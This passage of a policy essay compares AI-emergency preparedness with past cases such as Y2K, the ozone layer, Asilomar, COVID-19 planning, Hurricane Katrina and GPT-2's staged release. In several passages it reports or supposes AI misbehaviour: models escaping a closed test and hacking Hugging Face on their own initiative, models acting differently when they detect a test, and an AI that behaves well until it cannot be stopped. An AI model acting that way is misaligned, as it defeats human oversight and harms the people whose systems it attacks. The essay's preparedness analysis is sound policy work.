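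Mengesha and colleagues also tested whether the priorities depended on what a government wanted. One rule counted how often a capability would help without doing serious harm, another covered only the worst scenarios, and a third counted only cases where nothing else would work. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. A government could therefore start on both before its ministers agreed on how likely a catastrophe was or how much risk to accept.

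The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, or about one of the 28, and containing deployed models met it in 32%, or about nine. Coordination helps in nearly every crisis but rarely ends one, so a government that took only the cheap and popular measures could bring the right officials together but would lack the power to switch off AI systems.

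The researchers present these results as illustrations of their method. They rated the capabilities themselves, at most twice each, and covered 364 of the 1,820 possible pairs of capability and scenario. They also tried AI models as raters, but nobody has yet checked whether such ratings match those of experts. Many ratings are guesses about things no government has done. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so they can't be used to judge whether a particular country has the staff or legal powers it needs.

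The method also depends on prediction in less visible ways. Someone has to choose the four classes and the axes, and where several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers took the more severe. Counting every scenario equally is also a judgement about how much each one matters. The method doesn't determine how much to spend on each capability, or when, so a finance minister who can afford five of the 65 will still want to know which crises are more likely.

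The two methods can be combined, and Britain already does some of this. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment examined the country's 23 emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a separate team challenge the results. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it lacks a set of AI crises to test those capabilities against. That summer, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030 to help officials check whether policies would hold up in different futures, according to Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). These scenarios describe whole worlds, including one of rapid take-off and one of slow progress, rather than particular emergencies. Each of the pilot's scenarios fits at least two of them, so planners could use the official scenarios as a starting point.

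### What governments have rehearsed

The table lists the main powers a government would need in an AI emergency and shows whether governments have each one and whether they have used it under pressure.

| What a government needs | What exists | What is only a promise or proposal | Practice so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To test models for danger | Britain's AI Security Institute | A legal right of access in Britain | Regular tests of new models, with the companies' consent |
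| To learn of incidents | Reporting duties in California and the EU | New York's duty, which applies from January 2027, and a duty in Britain | SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in |
| To block or withdraw a model | China's assessments before release and the European Commission's powers over models on the market | California's emergency shutdown order | China's assessments mainly concern content |
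| To cut off rented computers | General police and court powers, which vary by country | Emergency powers designed for AI | Little public evidence of any |
| To run an emergency response | China's four-phase system and Britain's 23 general capabilities | A named lead body for each kind of AI crisis | Long use against other disasters, but not against an escaped model |
| To warn other states | Existing contacts between governments | The Paris Call's shared alerts | Little public evidence of any |

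Some exercises have covered similar incidents. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise in which officials and companies talked through their response to an AI security incident. Researchers in Britain later simulated such an incident and interviewed 25 experts for a study of how AI-generated falsehoods spread after a crisis, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026). Neither exercise would have shown whether a government could remove an escaped model from a foreign server before it copied itself again.

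Such a rehearsal would not need a new law or an agreed forecast. The government could present the duty officers with a fictional AI escape, run the exercise in real time, and record who called whom, which orders the lawyers thought the government could give, and how long a cloud company took to answer. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive preparations that would make the test more useful: choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking the government's contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three, people built the networks they needed during the crisis itself.

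## Past dangers that preparation averted

Preparation sometimes starts earlier. In the 1990s companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Year 2000 computer bug before it had done much damage. Scientists and officials also acted early against damage to the ozone layer, risky gene experiments and asteroid strikes. There is strong evidence that preparation prevented a disaster only in the case of the ozone layer, though people often call all four efforts successes.

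### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage space by writing years with two digits. In 1999 a program could work out that someone born in 1965 was 34 (99 − 65), but in 2000 it would get −65 (00 − 65). Software that sorted or compared dates could fail in the same way. This was the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Some systems failed years early. In 1992 a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88", according to Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017).

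Specialists saw the Year 2000 computer problem coming decades ahead. A former IBM manager said in a Columbia Engineering oral history that IBM knew about it "pretty early", but that he paid it little attention until the 1990s. The US government did not set up a national council until February 1998, 23 months before the deadline.

The evidence for the Year 2000 problem was unusually good, because engineers could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. When a Swedish utility tried it in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, of which 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) had a fault. Such tests proved that the fault was real but suggested that it was rare in machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts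 expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. By the end of 1999 the estimate was 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

Estimates of the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs range from $300 billion to $500 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries. A botched repair cut off the Pentagon's satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the worst British failure, a hospital computer system miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

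Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger before 2000, would have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and fixed the others only if they failed. He cites Italy, where the official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. A British advisory group told travellers to stay away from Italy that winter, but little went wrong there.

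Italy did work on the problem, though. In 1999 it spent about $97 per telephone line (a crude stand-in for the number of computers), compared with $195 in the United States. That money also bought more repairs than it would have earlier. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up under the United Nations, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but later fell to a few cents, because early starters had paid for better tools. Quiggin replies that Australia should then have waited too. But in 1996 experts expected the price to rise above $4, and it would not have fallen if everyone had waited.

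Small businesses are better evidence for Quiggin's argument, because many of them used the same kinds of computers as companies in the same country that had prepared. Many small American firms did little to prepare and had few reported problems. In surveys taken before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public had noticed almost none of them. Most faults in ordinary office software were apparently cheap to fix after they appeared. Quiggin is probably right about those systems, but his argument doesn't cover reactors or card payments, and he never proposed leaving critical systems alone.

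The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of the spending was unnecessary. The research company IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion, a little over a fifth of its estimate of worldwide spending. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers. Almost everyone who has judged the matter had a stake in it. Thomas led the accounting firm Deloitte's Y2K services, the Senate committee and the Cooperation Center were assessing their own work, and Quiggin had a prediction to defend. Quiggin found no serious government evaluation afterwards.

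### The preparedness paradox

In NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, calls Y2K the best example of the preparedness paradox. The better people prepare for a danger, the less damage it does, so their preparation looks less necessary.

Suppose someone in December 1999 thought Y2K was equally likely to be a serious danger or a trivial one. Repaired systems would probably run smoothly either way, perhaps with a 95% chance if the danger was serious and 99% if it was trivial. A quiet January among repaired systems would then lower the chance that the danger was serious only from 50% to 49%. Unrepaired systems might have had only a 20% chance of running smoothly if the danger was serious, and the same 99% if it was trivial, so a quiet January among those would lower it from 50% to 17%. This is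 why people debating Y2K keep returning to Italy and small businesses, where fewer systems were repaired.

The paradox also protects people who waste money, because they can claim that their efforts prevented a disaster when none occurs. Quiggin writes that a company manager who proposed waiting for faults to appear risked blame and lawsuits if one did, while a manager who overspent risked almost nothing. The best protection against both mistakes is to collect evidence beforehand, as Chrysler did with its clocks, or to leave some harmless systems unrepaired and see how they do.

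### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from that light, in two steps:

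Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss caused by them. The case for further action then seemed to weaken, as the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to reduce CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", because the models left out reactions on ice particles in polar clouds.

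In September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Research flights over Antarctica confirmed the role of chlorine within weeks. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

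Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought early regulation, but in 1986 it said it could develop alternatives in about five years if rules created a market for them. Many spray cans needed only a cheap hydrocarbon gas or a pump instead. Some of the new refrigerants turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion worldwide up to 2060 and bring $459 billion in benefits to fishing, farming and materials, excluding health effects.

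In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065, and the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern summer. This probably overstates the harm avoided, since governments would have reacted as people began to sunburn more quickly. Scientists also have evidence independent of the simulation that the Montreal Protocol worked. They have measured a decline in atmospheric chlorine since the 1990s and the first signs of ozone recovery over Antarctica, and they understand the chemistry that connects the two. Atmospheric measurements also help detect violations of the treaty. In 2018 researchers reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC, later traced much of it to eastern China, and then saw the emissions fall.

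### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, told a summer school in Sicily about his plan to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from another virus. About eighty people argued until midnight about the hazards of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, later warned Berg that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories that also lives in human intestines. Berg put off the experiments. By 1973 other researchers had made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA.

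In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments voluntarily. They had no example of harm to cite, but they were concerned about infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance", as quoted in *Trust in Science*. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

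The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and concluded that the research should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Physical protection ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers. For some experiments researchers also had to use bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw the money, while companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated.

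The main drawbacks of the precautions were delay and extra equipment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, the Yale scientist Francis Black objected that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the search for ways to control cancer.

The danger from recombinant DNA seems to have been close to nil. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, accepted that the people who saw no risk had been right. By then, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and had learned that species exchange DNA in nature. The precautions could still be reasonable, because, as Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference*, even a small chance of a plague can justify a short delay. Scientists still dispute whether the organisers should have known better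 from the facts available in 1975, and Grace found no strong evidence either way.

The Asilomar rules might not have been enough if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace also gives the example of a laboratory from which an organism escapes about once a month. Safety rules that halve the escapes are very useful if the organism causes stomach aches, but if it would wreck civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. Asilomar improved laboratory safety in general, at a time when many newcomers to the field had no training in handling microbes. Otherwise, it is best seen as a reasonable response to a false alarm.

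### Asteroids

Asteroids are the only one of these dangers with a known base rate, because scientists can count craters and the objects that cross Earth's path. NASA estimates that an asteroid at least one kilometre wide, large enough to do damage worldwide, hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of such asteroids within ten years, and it passed that mark around 2011. None of those it found is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. If astronomers have ruled out 90% of these asteroids, the remaining chance of an impact is about 1 in 50,000 per century, a reduction achieved without deflecting any of them.

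The search for smaller objects is less advanced. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide, which nobody had detected beforehand, exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people.

NASA has also tested a way to deflect asteroids. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. NASA had defined success as changing the asteroid's orbit of nearly 12 hours by at least 73 seconds, and astronomers measured a change of about 33 minutes. The mission cost around $325 million, roughly a thousandth of the lowest estimate of what Y2K preparations cost.

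Good measurement limits the expense and disruption of false alarms. In February 2025 the calculated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1%, but within a week further observations had reduced it almost to zero, and no government had to evacuate anyone or launch anything. Planetary defence, the work of finding and deflecting objects that could hit Earth, has not yet prevented an impact, but it has located most of the largest ones and shown that a spacecraft can push a small asteroid.

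### How far the conditions hold for AI

The four cases were chosen mostly because they ended well, so they can't prove what made them succeed, and some failures may have had the same advantages. Such success may also be unusual. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases in which private actors restrained a risky technology largely on their own and in circumstances somewhat like AI's. Still, the four cases have enough in common to suggest what helps.

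| Condition | Y2K | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA | Asteroids | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear mechanism | Yes | Yes, except over the poles | No | Yes | Yes for hacking, only in part for loss of control |
| Few actors | No | Yes, a few large producers | Yes, a small field with one main funder | Yes, a few space agencies | Few developers at the frontier, many users of published weights |
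| Affordable substitute or remedy | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Yes | One successful test | Only for some uses |
| Deadline or measurement | Both | Measurement | Neither at first | Measurement | Neither for the danger as a whole |

The way AI hacking could cause harm is about as clear as it was for Y2K, since testers have watched models find flaws and break into computers. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate because some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Y2K and asteroids didn't pose this problem, since Chrysler's computers couldn't tell a test from the real New Year and observing an asteroid doesn't change its course.

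A few companies build frontier models, much as a few chemical companies made CFCs. But no funder has the power over these companies that the NIH had over biologists, and copying a model with published weights doesn't require a factory. Y2K suggests that the number of actors matters less than what each of them gains, since millions of organisations repaired their software to protect themselves. An AI company that slows down alone mostly protects other people. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974, and Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work again where economic self-interest was strong.

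New refrigerants replaced CFCs, but frontier AI models have no safe substitute yet, because the abilities that make them dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. Partial substitutes do exist. Anthropic's filters, for example, send hacking requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's extra monitoring of training runs suggests that some safeguards are affordable too.

AI compares worst with these cases on measurement. Advanced AI has no fixed date like Y2K's, and no single measure of the danger that everyone accepts, like the amount of ozone over Antarctica. Governments also had time to correct the Montreal Protocol. They took 13 years to get from a hypothesis to a treaty and five more to strengthen it, and the ozone layer can still heal over several decades. With AI, there may not be that much time, and the damage may not be reversible.

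Software repair is the closest match between AI and any of these cases. AI models are finding flaws faster than people can fix them, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing showed. Y2K is evidence that organisations can repair a great deal of software quickly if their leaders are forced to act. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that auditors could not approve their accounts without proof that essential systems would survive the date change. Thomas credits such pressure with getting the attention of company boards. Auditors could ask for similar proof about unpatched flaws. Y2K had a single deadline, however, while attackers keep looking for new flaws, so auditors would have to keep asking.

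## Missed warnings, false alarms and rules made after disasters

British officials rehearsed for a pandemic three years before COVID-19, and American officials rehearsed for a flood in New Orleans a year before Hurricane Katrina. Neither group was ready when the disaster came. Governments have also acted early against dangers that never arrived, and some of those precautions hurt people.

### Britain's flu plan and COVID-19

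*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Britain's 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for a new infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people, and an outbreak of some other new disease that killed 200. Planners had modelled the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed infection in Britain. COVID-19, also a coronavirus disease, killed more than 200,000 people there.

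Several witnesses told the inquiry that nobody could have foreseen the Covid-19 pandemic. Hallett disagreed, because SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could jump to humans and kill them. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, said officials couldn't plan for everything and didn't have the staff to work through many scenarios. That is a fair point about a list of hundreds of dangers, but a weaker excuse for having no scenario between 200 deaths and 820,000.

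The plan also had a fault that would have mattered even in a flu pandemic. It treated mass infection as inevitable and focused on coping with the sick and the dead, so officials gave little thought to what they would need to slow the spread, such as a testing and contact-tracing system that could grow quickly. When COVID-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy and had to build mass testing from scratch.

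Rehearsals had exposed some of these gaps. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before, and agreed on 12 actions. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and it didn't finish a briefing on South Korea's experience or a plan for quarantine.

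A larger exercise that October, Cygnus, involved more than 950 people and simulated a severe flu pandemic. It showed that Britain's plans and capabilities were not enough to cope. The government set up a board to fix the problems, but the board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

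The first failure was one of foresight, because the scenarios were too narrow. But by 2016 officials had written down much of what was missing, and the later failures were in making decisions and carrying them out. Hallett wrote with the benefit of hindsight, and nobody can say how many lives a better plan would have saved. It is still hard to defend holding an exercise without making anyone responsible for acting on its findings.

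### A score for preparedness

The Global Health Security Index was meant to measure how ready each country was for an epidemic. Its first edition came out in October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then suffered very high death tolls. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found little relationship between countries' scores and their COVID-19 deaths up to July 2020. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the index had failed.

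Later data fit the index better. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared scores and deaths in Britain and the major countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths per person.

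The early results arose partly because well-prepared countries are better at counting their dead and tend to have older populations, which COVID-19 hit hardest. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both. It found that a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower after 300 days, with a plausible range from no difference to nearly 20% lower.

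Preparedness therefore probably helped, but it explains little of the difference between countries. A correlation of −0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation, and vaccines may explain part of that. The weak point was most likely decision-making, since a country can have excellent laboratories but leaders who act late. Rankings of countries by their AI laws and testing institutes will have the same problem.

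### Hurricane Pam

Emergency planners had long known that a large, slow hurricane could flood New Orleans, much of which lies below sea level. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, describes their attempts to prepare. In August 2000, Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan. FEMA didn't respond, but it hired a contractor the next year. Budget problems and new duties in homeland security kept interrupting the work, which didn't receive substantial funding until March 2004.

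In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent eight days working through an imaginary hurricane called Pam. The scenario predicted 67,000 deaths, failed hospital generators, and hundreds of thousands of people needing evacuation after the flood. The organisers had left evacuation before the storm out of the exercise to save money, and partly because other plans covered it. They postponed a follow-up session in September because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. FEMA was focused on other threats, and PBS (2006) reported that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises in 2004 were about hurricanes.

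The planners met again in July 2005 and estimated that they had done less than 10% of the work on transport. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a hurricane struck, but no level of government arranged them. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina made landfall.

The unfinished plans did some good. Rescuers followed the idea of taking people from flooded houses to the nearest high ground, and medical teams used two of the treatment areas that the exercise had called for. But many of those rescued waited for days on dry patches of ground, without food or water, before anyone collected them. The disaster killed more than 1,500 people, according to the Senate's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*. The toll was far below Pam's prediction, largely because most residents left before the storm.

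The project failed first on funding and then on execution. FEMA had committed about $1.5 million to it by August 2005, so the missing $15,000 was 1% of that. According to the Senate report, the state could have paid it. But money alone wouldn't have been enough. New Orleans had reserved buses but had too few qualified drivers, and someone had to solve that problem before the storm.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

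In February 1976 laboratories identified a new flu virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, it had spread among more than 200 recruits, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. The government's advisers recommended vaccinating the whole country. They had to hurry, because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to produce them.

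The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, but the pandemic never came. Doctors then found that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the campaign on 16 December. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the number of cases at 450, or one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Some of those people would have developed the syndrome anyway. The article also describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination.

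Two of the campaign's leaders defended it thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). They argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. The campaign's budget of $137 million was small compared with the cost of a pandemic. Sencer had lost his job as director of the Center for Disease Control over the affair, so he had a reputation to defend. He and Millar did accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate.

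One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared again. Sencer and Millar reply that flu would have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. To use invented numbers, suppose that vaccinating in advance would have saved 10,000 more lives in a pandemic than waiting for a second outbreak. If the chance of a pandemic was 2% in spring, vaccinating early would have saved 200 more lives on average. If the chance had fallen to 0.1% by December, after months without another outbreak, it would have saved ten, which seems too few to justify 450 cases of a serious illness. Making the vaccine in March was therefore easier to justify than continuing to inject it in December.

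The government had tied the two decisions together. President Gerald Ford announced the campaign himself, which made it harder to change course, as Sencer and Millar acknowledge. Scheduling a review of the plan for September would have taken almost no effort.

### Germany's nuclear exit

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly power plant data from 2010 to 2017, to predict which plants would have run. Most of the replacement power came from coal, with some from gas and imported electricity.

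In their main estimate, Jarvis and colleagues found that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, mostly from those deaths. A second method, which relied on pollution monitors near the plants, put the damage from early deaths at about half as much. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

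Closing reactors also removes the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost Japan between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. Closing the German reactors would be worth $12 billion a year only if they would otherwise have had such an accident every 28 to 63 years. At the low end of the later estimate, the interval grows to between one and two centuries. Germany had run reactors since the 1960s without an accident on that scale, so the precaution probably did more harm than good, even if the true number of deaths is well below 1,100.

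The policy was nevertheless popular, with 81% of residents in favour in 2015. A reactor accident has a date, a place and victims whom reporters can interview, but nobody can identify the people who died because a coal plant ran for more hours. A rule on AI could do similarly hidden harm, for example if it drove users from a closely monitored model to a downloaded one that nobody monitors.

### GPT-2

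In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

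Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of keeping other scientists from checking its work. They still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm that makes the public less likely to believe the next warning. Defenders answer that the delay lasted only nine months, was easy to reverse, and gave researchers time to study how well people and software could detect machine-written text. They add that it let OpenAI practise a cautious release before it had a model that needed one.

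OpenAI's fear of misuse was probably exaggerated for GPT-2 itself. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and no wave of misuse followed. The quiet nine months of OpenAI's delay are weaker evidence, because the delay may have prevented some misuse. People later used much better models to produce large amounts of spam online, so OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of harm but expected it too soon. Its mistake did little harm because the precaution was small and temporary.

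### Why laws follow disasters

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a theory of why governments ignore a danger for years and then legislate in weeks. It describes three mostly separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have drafted, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A law becomes possible when the three meet. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and it usually closes soon, as attention moves on or people conclude that they have dealt with the problem.

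A disaster can open such a window. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful, and become known to the public and officials at almost the same time. A disaster tended to change policy more when an organised group was ready to explain it and press for a remedy. A community of scientists and engineers did this for earthquakes, but no equally strong group existed for hurricanes at the time.

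The American drug law of 1962 is an example of a rule made after a disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices, but his bill was much weaker by the summer of 1962. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies in other countries, mostly in Europe. President John F. Kennedy signed a stronger bill 87 days after the article.

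The new law is best known for requiring companies to prove that a drug works. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it under an older law that required proof of safety. Congress did tighten the rules on experimental drugs, which mattered because the manufacturer had already given thalidomide to thousands of Americans in supposed trials. The rest of the law came largely from what Kefauver's staff and the drug regulators already wanted. Similarly, an earlier German government had planned to close all the country's nuclear reactors by about 2022, and its successor returned to a version of that plan within three months of the Fukushima accident.

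### The case for and against waiting for a warning shot

Some people who worry about AI expect a warning shot, a smaller disaster or near miss that would persuade governments to prevent a larger one. In most technologies, small failures are much more common than large ones. If small AI disasters are nine times as common as catastrophes, and the two occur independently, there is a 90% chance that the first event will be a small one. Proposals for new laws already exist. A Democratic aide told Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, a report for the news site Axios, that politicians in Washington can put party differences aside in a crisis. The aide gave COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis as examples.

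The warning may never come, however. An AI system that could plan well enough to escape human control might behave well until nobody could stop it, with no small failures first. An engineered virus could also kill millions of people in the first successful attack. Even if there were a 90% chance of a warning, governments might have only an even chance of understanding it and passing an adequate law in time. The chance that the warning would prevent a catastrophe would then be 45%.

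Smaller warnings preceded both COVID-19 and Katrina, and Hallett and *Hurricane Pam* describe how officials responded to them.

| Warning | Who received it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Taiwan, which had a serious outbreak | In 2020 it traced and quarantined contacts within days |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Britain, which had one confirmed case | Reports called for more contact tracers and laboratory capacity, but no system for a large outbreak |
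| Hurricane Georges, 1998, which turned away from New Orleans at the last moment | Louisiana | Planning began in 1999, but serious funding took until 2004 |
| Swine flu pandemic, 2009, which was milder than expected | Britain | A false sense of security |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | FEMA | Its director supported planning for catastrophes, but the next workshop was in July 2005 |
| MERS, 2015 | South Korea, which had a serious outbreak | A network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and more isolation beds |

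Taiwan and South Korea prepared well after suffering real harm, while Britain and Louisiana escaped the worst and prepared slowly or not at all. Six cases don't prove a rule, but they suggest that governments learn much less from a near miss than from actual harm. The mild flu of 2009 may even have done damage by persuading British officials that their system worked.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from an incident. In a recent attack on South Korean financial firms, a hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Politicians could blame China, open models, Anthropic or the banks, depending on whom they already distrusted. They might propose a different law in each case, and most of those laws wouldn't have prevented the theft.

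A law passed in a hurry may also prepare a country for a repeat of the last disaster but leave it less prepared for a different one. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the United States reorganised its emergency agencies around terrorism. PBS reported that this focus had left FEMA unprepared for a natural disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. An AI law written after a cyberattack could likewise require better defences for banks and power stations but do nothing about biological weapons.

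### How politicians responded in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed other hacks that their models had carried out on their own initiative. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that only OpenAI's model had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases the companies had given the models internet access, sometimes by accident.

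Companies and some governments responded to the July break-in. OpenAI paused part of its training, US senators opened an investigation, and California, where people were already working on the next AI safety law, moved towards stronger powers. But in October, Curi reported that AI executives saw no chance of Congress passing regulation for now.

This fits Kingdon's theory reasonably well, because the problem was visible and proposals existed, but national politics hadn't changed. California's quicker response also fits Birkland's finding that organised advocates matter, although a state with so many AI companies might have acted anyway. Both those who expect a warning shot to be enough and those who doubt it can cite this episode, since California responded quickly and Congress did not.

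The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is limited evidence for either side. It injured nobody, and the public learned about it from company statements, so it lacked most of what makes a focusing event powerful. It is better evidence about near misses than about disasters. As with Britain's single case of SARS, the people closest to the problem took it seriously, but most others did not have to.

### The companies rehearse for the day after

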